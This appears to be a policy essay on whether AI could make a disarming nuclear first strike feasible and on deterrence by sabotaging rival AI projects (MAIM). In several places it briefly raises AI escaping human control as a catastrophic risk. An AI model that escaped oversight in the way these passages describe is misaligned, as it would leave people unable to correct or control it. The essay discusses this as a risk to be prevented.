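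Underwater drones could search more closely, but if each could detect a quiet submarine 10 kilometers away, watching 100 million square kilometers of ocean would take at least 318,000 of them. The number rises to about 1.3 million if the range is 5 kilometers, and to about 32 million if it is one kilometer. Present drones also have limited endurance and struggle to communicate covertly. Some would have to operate in waters that the other side controls, where its navy could sabotage them.

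Pimpale would begin the search for submarines with satellites. Radar satellites can detect the wakes of moving submarines in certain conditions, and satellites that measure depth with pulses of light might find even stationary ones down to about 200 meters, though only in clear weather. Both methods locate a submarine only briefly. A submarine moving at 10 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within about 300 square kilometers an hour after a satellite spots it, and within about 181,000 square kilometers after a day. Pimpale therefore thinks only drones could follow submarines consistently, and expects AI research to make drones much better at operating on their own.

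An attacker might avoid searching the whole ocean by using drones to follow each missile submarine from its port, as American submarines sometimes did with Soviet ones. In peacetime most countries have only a few at sea. But Russia and China mostly keep theirs near home, where their own sensors and ships can protect them. A captain can also choose a route at random. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), uses the example of a general who picks a line of attack by tossing a coin in private. However intelligent an AI is, it cannot predict the result without information it has no way to get. It could not predict a random route either, so it would have to observe the submarine.

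Winter-Levy reports that Tom Stefanick, who has worked through many of these moves and countermoves, expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least the next 20 years. That seems reasonable if research continues at roughly its usual pace, but AI might speed it up. Suppose a good way to track submarines would take 20 years to develop without AI, with half the time going to analysis and half to sea trials and construction. If AI made the analysis ten times faster, the project would still take 11 years. If analysis were nine-tenths of the work, the same speedup would cut the project to less than four years.

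Finding nearly all of the submarines might not be enough, because each can carry up to 200 warheads. In the earlier example of ten submarines, a 95 percent chance of sinking each one left only a 60 percent chance of sinking them all.

### Launchers on the road

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training software to recognize them. If the software can narrow down where a launcher might be, an attacker needs fewer warheads to hit it.

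The countermeasures can be very cheap. Lalwani cites the nuclear analyst Thomas MacDonald, who suggests hanging nets over roads, building decoys and, in a crisis, attacking the satellites. In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that such measures would soon stop being cheap. If a country hides its launchers in tunnels, for example, satellites might detect engine exhaust seeping out. The country would then have to seal the tunnels or switch to electric vehicles, and its launchers would no longer be inexpensive trucks using ordinary roads. Pimpale considers finding launchers the most technically feasible part of a disarming attack.

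An attacker might not have to search for mobile launchers. Russia and China keep theirs in garrison in peacetime, so Pimpale thinks a surprise attack would be the easiest kind to carry out. This weakens arguments that rely on how well launchers hide, but Moscow and Beijing could reduce the vulnerability without advanced technology by sending some launchers out on patrol.

AI might also improve missile guidance enough for an attacker to use very small warheads. Pimpale estimates that deaths might then fall from millions to tens of thousands. His estimate mainly concerns attacks on silos, which are usually far from large cities. A 1986 simulation he cites estimated that attacks on American bomber bases alone would kill 4.2 to 6.7 million people immediately. Smaller warheads would have to reduce that toll about a hundredfold to bring it into the tens of thousands.

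Planners also cannot rehearse a disarming strike. Fearon contrasts it with running a national air traffic system, where engineers can learn from experience. A disarming strike happens once, against a particular enemy, and its planners have only simulations to go on. AI might improve the simulations, but it would be hard to tell whether it had. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further and argues that it may be computationally impossible to combine the sensor data well enough, even with extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist also expects AI to make deception more effective and calls the technology a "fog of war machine."

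### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker who could not destroy every weapon might try to stop the other side from firing the rest. The American system for commanding nuclear forces consists of more than 150 smaller systems, including satellites, radars, command centers and communications links. AI could make it easier to track mobile command posts, but it might have more effect on software. Pimpale points out that Anthropic's Mythos model has already discovered software vulnerabilities. He thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a warning system but could perhaps confuse or delay it. A delay of minutes or hours might give the attacker enough time to destroy more silos or find more launchers.

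Some parts of these systems are almost immune to better AI. Certain bunkers are about 700 meters underground and could probably survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knew exactly where they were. Goldstein and Salib (2025, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*) add that the weapons themselves use fairly old technology and are not connected to a network, so nobody can hack them directly. Attackers would probably need prolonged access to an enemy's command network, and if the enemy noticed, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. The enemy can also use AI to find and repair its own vulnerabilities.

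Even a successful attack on the leadership may not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Russia's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, is meant to allow retaliation after the leaders are killed, but accounts differ on how it works. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically. Pimpale writes that it transfers launch authority to people in a bunker, and that Soviet planners considered full automation but thought it too likely to start a war by accident.

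Fearon considers what would happen if AI could instead manipulate the people in the system, including the leaders. He says he has no answer, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

Pimpale thinks disrupting retaliation would be necessary but not sufficient, and that it depends less on AI than the rest of the plan does. An attacker would still have to find the submarines and launchers and deal with any missiles that were still launched.

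### Intercepting what survives

Missile defense matters so much to Pimpale's argument because it makes the rest of the attack easier. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying all of the enemy's submarines, and the same chance for its mobile launchers and for its silos. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 73 percent chance of destroying all three. Adding a missile defense with a 90 percent chance of stopping everything that survives raises the chance of escaping retaliation to about 97 percent. By Brodie's inequality, if the loss from retaliation is 1,000, the gain needed to justify the attack falls from about 370 to 28.

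Existing defenses are nowhere near that good. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead. If one submarine survived and fired 80 warheads, the 44 interceptors would stop about 24. For a better than 90 percent chance of stopping all 100 warheads in an attack without decoys, a defender would need nine interceptors per warhead, or 900 in all.

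AI could improve missile defenses by predicting trajectories faster and telling real warheads from decoys, and it might help produce new materials that make interceptors lighter and more agile. However, the software would need good data on enemy decoys, which an enemy has strong reason to hide. Winter-Levy suggests that a country could even plant misleading data by changing how its missiles behave in tests it expects others to watch. An attacker could also launch from unexpected directions, attack the defenses themselves or use hypersonic weapons that maneuver in flight.

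A state could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Pimpale doubts its value because he thinks conventional torpedoes could stop it and because it can only reach coastal targets. Fearon suggests that a state facing good missile defenses might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance, since smugglers get large quantities of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them. Smuggling is harder to dismiss than Poseidon, though a government that hid bombs abroad would risk their discovery or theft.

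### Whether the barrier is cost

Pimpale's argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, the cost of stopping a missile relative to the cost of building one. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a country can add 100 missiles for $100 million, but its rival has to spend $1 billion to stop them and will eventually give up. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million, the rival can stop the same 100 missiles for $10 million. Building more missiles would then no longer protect a country that falls behind in AI.

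The example assumes that one interceptor reliably stops one missile. With three warheads on each missile, and the same standard of nearly always stopping them all, the results look like this:

| Interceptor | Interceptors needed per missile | Cost of canceling a $1 million missile |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, always hits, missile has one warhead | 1 | $10 million |
| $100,000, always hits, missile has one warhead | 1 | $100,000 |
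| $100,000, hits 55% of the time, missile has three warheads | 27 | $2.7 million |
| $100,000, hits 90% of the time, missile has three warheads | 9 | $900,000 |

With today's accuracy, a missile would still cost less than the defense against it even if interceptors became a hundred times cheaper. With much better accuracy, the two would cost about the same, and a few decoys would make the missile cheaper again. Pimpale would reply that the attacker only has to intercept the missiles that survive a first strike. If the strike destroys 95 percent of them, even the defense that needs 27 interceptors per missile costs only about $135,000 for each missile the other side builds, plus the cost of the strike. This is a good reply, but it means cheap interceptors do not end mutual vulnerability unless the attacker can also find the submarines and launchers.

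Interceptors in orbit, which Golden Dome would also use, can destroy a missile before it releases its warheads, but a defense needs a great many of them. Pimpale assumes that stopping ten missiles fired together from one place would take 100,000 interceptors. He estimates that AI and cheaper rockets could bring the total cost, including launch, to about $20 billion, which is $200,000 per interceptor and $2 billion per missile in the salvo. That is affordable for his purpose, which is only to catch the missiles of a submarine that the attacker missed. But a submarine may carry 20 missiles, which would double the cost, and two submarines close together would double it again.

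The estimate of $200,000 is also very optimistic. It assumes that launching a kilogram into orbit will cost $100. Pimpale puts the current price at about $1,600, at which the launches alone would cost $160 billion. The American Enterprise Institute's $6 trillion scenario works out at about $70 million per interceptor, some 350 times Pimpale's $200,000.

Pimpale supports his forecast with the accounts of two small rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Of their spending, 28 to 48 percent goes to research and development, 21 or 22 percent to administration, sales and similar costs, and the rest to building and launching rockets. If AI did all of the research and administration for free, a company's costs would fall by a factor of between two and about three. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of building and launching would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Some of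 that cost is engineering, and parts can become much cheaper. For example, a sensor that satellites use to determine their orientation can cost over $100,000 while containing parts worth a few thousand, because manufacturers spread design and testing costs over very few units.

A tenfold reduction therefore seems possible but not conservative. It is also less than the hundredfold drop in Pimpale's own example, and would leave the interceptor costing $1 million, the same as the missile. In his longer study, he expects the price of an American ground-based interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, but thinks a company like SpaceX could cut it to around a quarter of the present price without AI. By those figures, AI accounts for about a sixfold reduction.

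Each American interceptor now sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, and Pimpale doubts that AI could make silos much cheaper, because the work is mostly manual labor and materials. Even with a $3 million interceptor, the combined cost would fall only from $91 million to $24 million, a factor of less than four. Pimpale therefore proposes that several interceptors share a launch site. He also concedes that producing hundreds of thousands of interceptors depends on unwritten practical knowledge of manufacturing, which AI may not easily supply. Fearon similarly argues that even a brilliant design for a new weapon needs factories, suppliers, and an armed force that has learned to use it, and that the people involved often disagree. Pimpale allows three to five years for building an effective defense, and the other side would see it being built.

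A country that is behind in AI might be able to copy the leader's advances. Pimpale estimated that the United States led China by about seven months in 2026. If the lead stays that short, China would have equally good AI long before the United States could finish its interceptors. Knowledge has spread quickly among AI companies. Researchers change jobs, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using its models' outputs to train their own. But Pimpale expects governments to guard AI secrets more closely once they see the military value of those secrets, and he thinks a lead could grow as better AI speeds up further AI development. He also assumes that Russia would rely on openly released models several years behind the best. In late 2026 the best open models were only months behind, although Russia would still need many chips to use them for weapons research.

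AI could plausibly make a disarming attack much more affordable for a country with a large, lasting lead, but Pimpale's figures do not show that a modest lead would be enough. On those figures, finding the submarines remains the hardest problem.

### Whether a deterrent only buys time

According to the online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a nuclear arsenal mostly gives a state time to develop its own AI and find new ways to retaliate. The essay argues that a state that cannot use this time might keep its deterrent for years but will eventually fall under its rivals' control.

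China would probably remain safe from the United States, because it has its own AI industry and could use it to protect its forces. Each improvement would make the success of an American attack less certain, which would give China time to make the next improvement. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay describes a future in which automated factories multiply the American and Chinese economies until nuclear weapons are Russia's only source of influence, and Russia then collapses politically as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm, and some depend on larger neighbors for fuel and food.

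The comparison with the Soviet Union is weak evidence, since the arms race was at most one of several causes of its collapse. North Korea suggests the opposite conclusion. Winter-Levy notes that the combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about a thousand times larger than North Korea's, yet the two countries cannot force it to concede anything it considers vital.

A powerful state could try to avoid a nuclear response by making many small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. This tactic seems a more realistic danger than economic collapse, and nuclear weapons have never fully prevented it, as Jervis's critics pointed out. But the stronger state would have to guess where the limit was. According to the same essay, a leader might put up with a great deal and then react violently to something minor.

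Goldstein and Salib reach a more limited conclusion, which seems right as long as arsenals survive. A country that loses the AI race could still protect its own territory with nuclear weapons, but it would have much less influence abroad and might lose every proxy war. They think the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, for example.

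### Speed, lead and confidence

Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that a fast enough breakthrough could change their conclusion. Winter-Levy thinks the answer depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that we may already be in the early stages of a cycle in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one, because AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

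Progress in AI research is weaker evidence about weapons development, because AI research happens mostly on computers. Pimpale concedes that even an infinitely capable AI would at some point stop speeding up a project, because people could not run the experiments fast enough. A government would still have to build its 100,000 interceptors and test its drones in the North Atlantic, and more computing would not shorten those sea trials.

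How much warning a government gets of a rival's advance depends on the kind of advance. It can see the rival launch satellites or deploy large numbers of drones at sea, and it will have years to respond. But it might not notice a sudden improvement in the software that analyzes images and signals the rival already collects. Mobile launchers would be the most exposed to such a breakthrough, because the attacker already has much of the data needed to find them. A short lead might be enough to threaten them, whereas a large missile defense would need a lead of several years.

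The last disagreement is about how sure a leader would have to be. Lalwani asks what would happen if advisers told a president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have to decide whether to believe this and, if so, whether to fire hundreds of warheads. In the earlier example, the attacker had a 97 percent chance of escaping retaliation and needed a gain of only 28. Suppose the president thinks there is a one-in-five chance that this estimate is wrong, perhaps because of an unknown countermeasure, and that retaliation is certain if it is. The chance of success falls to 78 percent, and the gain needed rises to about 285. Better sensors could raise the 97 percent figure but would do little to reduce the one-in-five chance of error, because such an attack has never happened and nobody can test it.

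History is also somewhat reassuring. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders doubted the public would accept such an attack. But leaders may be willing to accept some damage. Supporters of damage limitation see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. A government that cared less about its people, or expected to rebuild quickly with automated industry, would accept greater risk.

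### Fear of a capability nobody has yet

A state may respond to the threat of being disarmed before its rival can carry it out. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn made this argument early, in the RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). They warned that AI might expose submarines and mobile missiles, and that states might seek this ability for bargaining leverage even if they never meant to attack. Their rivals could not be sure of their intentions, which creates a security dilemma, and uncertainty about whether the technology will work adds to the problem.

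*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats beliefs about AI progress, as well as the progress itself, as a cause of the risks countries take with nuclear forces. Pimpale expects countries that doubt their deterrents to expand their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning, interfere with each other's satellites and attack each other's AI and chip industries. Goldstein and Salib think governments might give more people the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or build systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them.

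Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, worries that a government might feel compelled to strike first, even on incomplete information, if it believed its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. The superpowers had years to develop ideas like mutual assured destruction and set up channels for communicating, but Brundage thinks AI could change the military situation in weeks or months.

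Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a state starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over computer research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that in a crisis even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to use their weapons.

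If Fearon is right that vulnerability to nuclear attack is extremely hard to escape, the more dramatic responses are unnecessary as well as dangerous. Even he expects that states worried about their forces would build more weapons, with the risks of an arms race. Some precautions could easily do more harm than the threat. Suppose that preparing missiles to launch faster raises the chance of an accidental nuclear launch from 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year, or from about 1 to 5 percent over ten years. The change is worth making only if it reduces the chance of a disarming attack by at least four percentage points over that decade, and it is hard to believe that the chance of such an attack is anywhere near that high today.

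Other precautions carry less of this risk. Keeping more submarines at sea, building decoys and separating command systems from outside networks make a disarming strike harder without shortening the time leaders have to decide. They also work whether or not AI turns out to be as powerful as Pimpale fears.

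## Whether lasting safety from catastrophe requires keeping mutual vulnerability

More submarines at sea and better decoys might preserve mutual vulnerability for decades. That doesn't settle whether a civilization should want to live with it for centuries, because a balance that each generation manages well may still fail eventually.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, calls the goal existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. He counts anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential as an existential catastrophe, including extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a tyranny that never ends. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would qualify only if the survivors could never rebuild. Ord's personal estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years are about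 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and about 1 in 10 from AI that escapes human control.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, describes what the nuclear age might have looked like without a secure second strike. He asks what happens if some technology makes the devastation of civilization very likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. In one of his cases, the "safe first strike," a few powerful states can cause enormous destruction, and whichever attacks first can destroy the others' ability to retaliate. Even if none of them is aggressive, each has reason to attack out of fear that another will. Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons could have turned out this way if they had been much harder to hide and protect, and it was partly luck that they did not.

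Bostrom's general remedy is for governments to become much better at stopping dangerous individuals and at settling conflicts between them. Secure second-strike forces address the danger of a safe first strike and demand far less, since states can remain as suspicious and independent as before. But they do nothing about another of Bostrom's cases, in which ordinary people can build weapons of mass destruction. In the Perry World House volume, Fearon expects this to be the worst security problem that advanced AI brings. If anyone could design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Mutual vulnerability can therefore be at most one part of existential security.

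### The case for keeping mutual vulnerability

The case for keeping it rests on four premises:

1. A state that escapes vulnerability alone endangers its rivals.
2. Vulnerability prevents any single power from dominating the others.
3. Governments can keep their retaliatory forces able to survive an attack.
4. The yearly risk of nuclear war that remains is low enough to live with.

The first premise, Jervis's argument about city defenses, is the best supported of the four. Russia and China have reacted to American missile defense much as he would have expected.

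Fearon's version of the second premise draws on Schelling, who pointed out that nuclear weapons let a state hurt another country's people without first defeating its army. A country with far better factories and swarms of AI-guided drones would still run a terrible risk by invading a nuclear-armed state. AI may provide new ways to harm another country's population, but Fearon thinks these would only add to the ability each side already has to hold the other hostage. If permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe, deterring conquest in this way contributes to existential security as well as national security.

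It is an incomplete check, though. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the rest rely on a protector or on being left alone. Nuclear weapons also protect the governments that own them, including North Korea's, so a world divided among several nuclear-armed tyrannies could be stable and still count as one of Ord's catastrophes. They don't protect people from their own leaders, either. Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson and colleagues on how a head of state or company executive could seize power using an AI workforce loyal to one person.

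The third premise depends on how well states protect their forces and on whether AI can make those forces easier to find than to hide. That change seems unlikely soon but is hard to rule out over a century. Even if the first three premises hold, a policy meant to last indefinitely also depends on the fourth.

### How small yearly risks add up

If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is (1 − yearly risk)ⁿ. Risks that sound tolerable for one presidency become large over a few lifetimes:

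| Yearly risk | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Near misses show that the risk is not zero, but all three rows are compatible with the years without nuclear war.

This is the strongest argument for escape. Suppose mutual vulnerability carries a risk of 0.5 percent a year, and governments could end it through a single dangerous transition with a 10 percent chance of causing a nuclear war. Over 50 years, keeping vulnerability brings a 22 percent chance of war, so the transition looks better. The advantage depends heavily on the other assumptions:

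| Assumption | Chance of war if states keep vulnerability | Chance of war if they escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 50 years, and escape ends all risk at once | 22% | 10% |
| Only the next 20 years count | 10% | 10% |
| The next 200 years count | 63% | 10% |
| Escape takes 20 years to prepare | 22% | 19% |
| A risk of 0.3% a year remains after escape | 22% | 23% |
| Governments cut the yearly risk of vulnerability to 0.2% | 10% | 10% |

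The time horizon affects the result most. With a constant yearly risk and a long enough future, war becomes almost certain, and nearly any transition that ends the risk is worth making. Over two decades, the transition brings no gain. The last two rows matter more in practice. Escaping mutual vulnerability loses its advantage if the new world is only somewhat safer than the old one, and governments could do as well by making vulnerability less dangerous, for example by relying less on launch on warning.

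The annual risk of nuclear war could also fall over time. If it began at 0.5 percent and halved every 50 years, the chance of a nuclear war at any time in the future would be about 30 percent. That is still very high, but it shows that for lasting safety the annual risk has to keep falling but does not have to reach zero. The theory of mutual vulnerability does not explain why the risk would keep falling.

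The comparison also assumes that both paths risk the same disaster. Suppose one nuclear war in a hundred would end civilization permanently. A 22 percent chance of nuclear war then means about a 0.2 percent chance of existential catastrophe. If escaping vulnerability depends on superintelligent AI, and the 10 percent is the chance of permanently losing control of it, then escape carries about 45 times the existential risk. Someone who mainly wants to prevent the deaths of hundreds of millions could reasonably choose the transition, while someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction should reject it. Ord also estimates a higher existential risk from AI than from nuclear war.

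### Escaping alone

The numbers don't show who would escape mutual vulnerability. Bertrand Russell argued in 1946 that the West should press the Soviet Union to join a world government, even at the risk of war, while only the United States had the bomb. In the modern version, a country uses a lead in AI to disarm its rivals and then enforces peace.

For this to bring lasting safety, the leading country has to become invulnerable before anyone attacks to stop it, keep control of the technology that made it so, and treat everyone else decently afterwards. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept for the sake of argument that the first country to build AGI could dominate the world, but conclude that racing for it is in nobody's interest. If AGI brings domination, other states have a reason to start a war to prevent it, especially since the likely winner cannot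 convincingly promise not to use its power. They also list several largely independent risks, including takeover by uncontrolled AI and misuse by whoever controls it.

A state on its way to dominance would struggle to make credible promises, because the pressures that normally hold a state to its word would disappear once it dominated the rest. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, mentions that the United States could train its AI systems not to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a successor without that rule. He doubts that it would accept such a tight constraint, and China would have difficulty checking that it had. Anyone who thinks a single dominant power would be benign still has to explain why its rivals would believe that in time.

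### Escaping together

President Reagan proposed that both superpowers escape mutual vulnerability. In March 1983 he announced a missile defense research program that he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete, and he later offered to share the results with Moscow. Jervis's objection that one side's invulnerability endangers the other would not have applied if both countries had received equally good defenses at the same time. But at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not even share equipment for oil drilling or dairies.

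Charles Glaser had already argued that this would not be enough. In *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984), he considered a world in which both superpowers had perfect defenses. Neither could be sure its own would stay perfect, and each would have a strong incentive to find a way through the other's. A country that succeeded could threaten a rival that could not retaliate. The superpowers would also be more likely to fight a conventional war if they no longer feared a nuclear one.

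Imperfect defenses create a further problem because they work best against an enemy that has already lost most of its missiles. Suppose two countries each have 2,000 warheads and a defense that stops 95 percent of incoming warheads. If one country fires its whole force at the other's cities, 100 warheads get through. If the other country strikes first and destroys 90 percent of that force, only 200 warheads can be fired back, and 10 get through. Without defenses, 2,000 warheads would land in the first case and 200 in the second, and either number would be ruinous. Sharing the defenses would make the two countries equal, but it would also give each a reason to strike first.

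Relying on defenses also makes small changes in technology matter more. If 2,000 warheads are launched, a defense that stops 95 percent lets 100 through. Improving it to 99 percent cuts that number to 20, while slipping to 90 percent raises it to 200. Countries without defenses can ignore such changes, but countries that depend on defenses would have to watch each other constantly.

Disarmament avoids this by removing the missiles, but it makes cheating more valuable, as Dunn warned in *The Absolute Weapon*. A state that secretly adds ten warheads gains nothing when each side already has 500 hidden ones, but it gains a monopoly when both sides are supposed to have none. In a 2009 essay, *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?*, Schelling added that states able to build the bomb would keep plans to rebuild their arsenals quickly, and that in a crisis each would want to finish first. This is Brodie's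 wartime race to build the bomb, but between states that are better prepared for it.

Defenses and disarmament could make up for each other's weaknesses. A defense that is hopeless against 2,000 warheads might be good insurance against ten that a cheater had hidden. In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, Jonathan Schell proposed that countries give up nuclear weapons but keep defenses and the ability to rebuild their arsenals, so that a cheater would soon face retaliation. Reagan also defended his missile defense program as insurance against cheating.

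Replacing mutual vulnerability with disarmament and missile defenses is difficult because either order of steps carries risks. A country that builds its defenses before the cuts are complete gains the ability to strike first, while one that waits until afterwards spends years exposed to cheating. At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating their nuclear arsenals within ten years, but the talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine missile defense research to the laboratory during that time and Reagan refused.

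A joint exit from mutual vulnerability seems possible in principle, and it is the only kind of exit that does not depend on one state's good will. But it requires inspectors who could find a handful of hidden warheads, and governments that trust each other not to exploit a temporary advantage. Governments that had both would already face much less danger from mutual vulnerability.

### Threatening AI projects instead of cities

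A third policy applies mutual vulnerability to rivals' AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI.

According to this argument, a state with sole control of superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would prefer to wreck the project before it was finished. They could do this because training the best AI models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that a government cannot easily bury them. Knowing this, no state would expect a bid for dominance to succeed, and each would have a reason to negotiate instead.

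Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centers, and finally attacks on other targets. Starting with a mild attack is meant to give the other side a chance to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, also recommend that governments discuss in advance what would provoke them, accept inspections, and avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. The last recommendation follows the logic of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

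For existential security, MAIM has two attractions that nuclear deterrence lacks. When deterrence fails, the first things destroyed are machines. It also addresses the danger of AI that escapes control, which a threat to retaliate afterwards cannot do, because the victim might no longer be able to retaliate. Its weakness is that the conditions that stabilized the nuclear balance are mostly missing:

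| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Survivable retaliation | A state can wait, because its submarines can still reply after an attack | A state has to act before its rival finishes |
| Visible thresholds | Satellites and radars can detect a missile attack | Progress is gradual and partly hidden in software |
| No gain from going first | A first strike does not prevent ruinous retaliation | An early attack may preserve a lead or prevent defeat |

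### Whether sabotage can deter

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, checked MAIM for seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work. They found that it lacked four, including clear red lines, and the other three were uncertain. Sabotage might fail, for example, if a country rebuilt its data centers, moved the work elsewhere or spread it over many sites. The victim might also not know whom to blame.

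Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by preemption, as in American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, and does not depend on retaliation. They argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody ever learns who was responsible. This answers the point about blame, but it gives up the most valuable part of the nuclear comparison, because a government that relies on preemption cannot wait to see whether a warning is real. Also, unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack.

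*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worries about losing control of AI, questions whether sabotage can do more than delay a project. If sabotage disrupts a training run, the developer can return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have. In war games about superintelligence, the two sides often sabotage each other, and both projects continue more slowly.

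Delaying the leader may be enough if its lead is short. Suppose one country is seven months ahead, and each successful attack delays it by three months. Three attacks would erase the lead. But if the leader sabotages the follower equally well, the gap stays at seven months, and both countries have risked escalation without gaining anything.

### Seeing the threshold

A deterrent threat also has to be tied to an action the other side can avoid. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the point where a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help, which they call an intelligence recursion. They expect this recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. MIRI objects that this red line is the latest possible point to react. AI already does part of AI research, and its share grows in small steps, none of which would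 clearly justify an attack.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) focuses on how well rivals can observe each other's AI progress. Satellites can find data centers, and governments can track chip shipments, but better algorithms may matter just as much and leave much less evidence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less computing power than they expected. Spying on a rival's laboratory might reveal more, but it would look the same as stealing its methods.

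A government that observes AI projects poorly could attack many ordinary ones by mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 50 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that a government's intelligence services recognize 90 percent of the real bids but mistake 5 percent of the ordinary projects for bids. Only about 27 percent of the projects they report as threats would be real bids, so if the government attacked every reported project, nearly three-quarters of its attacks would hit the wrong target. A government could demand stronger evidence before it acted, but then it would miss more of the real bids.

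Inspections might help, as they did with nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, from another missile that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz think no comparable test can yet show experts on both sides what an AI system might do. MIRI also points out a circular problem. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

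Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never needed exact thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where that line is. Vague threats can deter, but vagueness is safer when the threatened state only has to refrain from one dramatic act, such as shutting down a power grid, than when it has to guess which of its ordinary business activities might provoke an attack.

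### Going first

MAIM looks weakest on the last condition. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each government expects its rival to attack if it seems close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, adds that leaders' beliefs matter more than the true state of the technology. He also doubts that China would necessarily want to attack. It might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, steal or copy the results, and put them to better use.

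An attack on data centers could bring retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might rather risk American domination than attack. The nuclear balance that MAIM is meant to protect could therefore prevent states from carrying out the attacks MAIM requires.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised similar doubts in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the paper called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and argued that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI program as by losing it to an attack. If so, the state has little to lose by continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act and sabotage is self-defense. They also argue that most of the dangers come from the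 race itself, and that agreed warnings and small early attacks would be safer than a sudden war.

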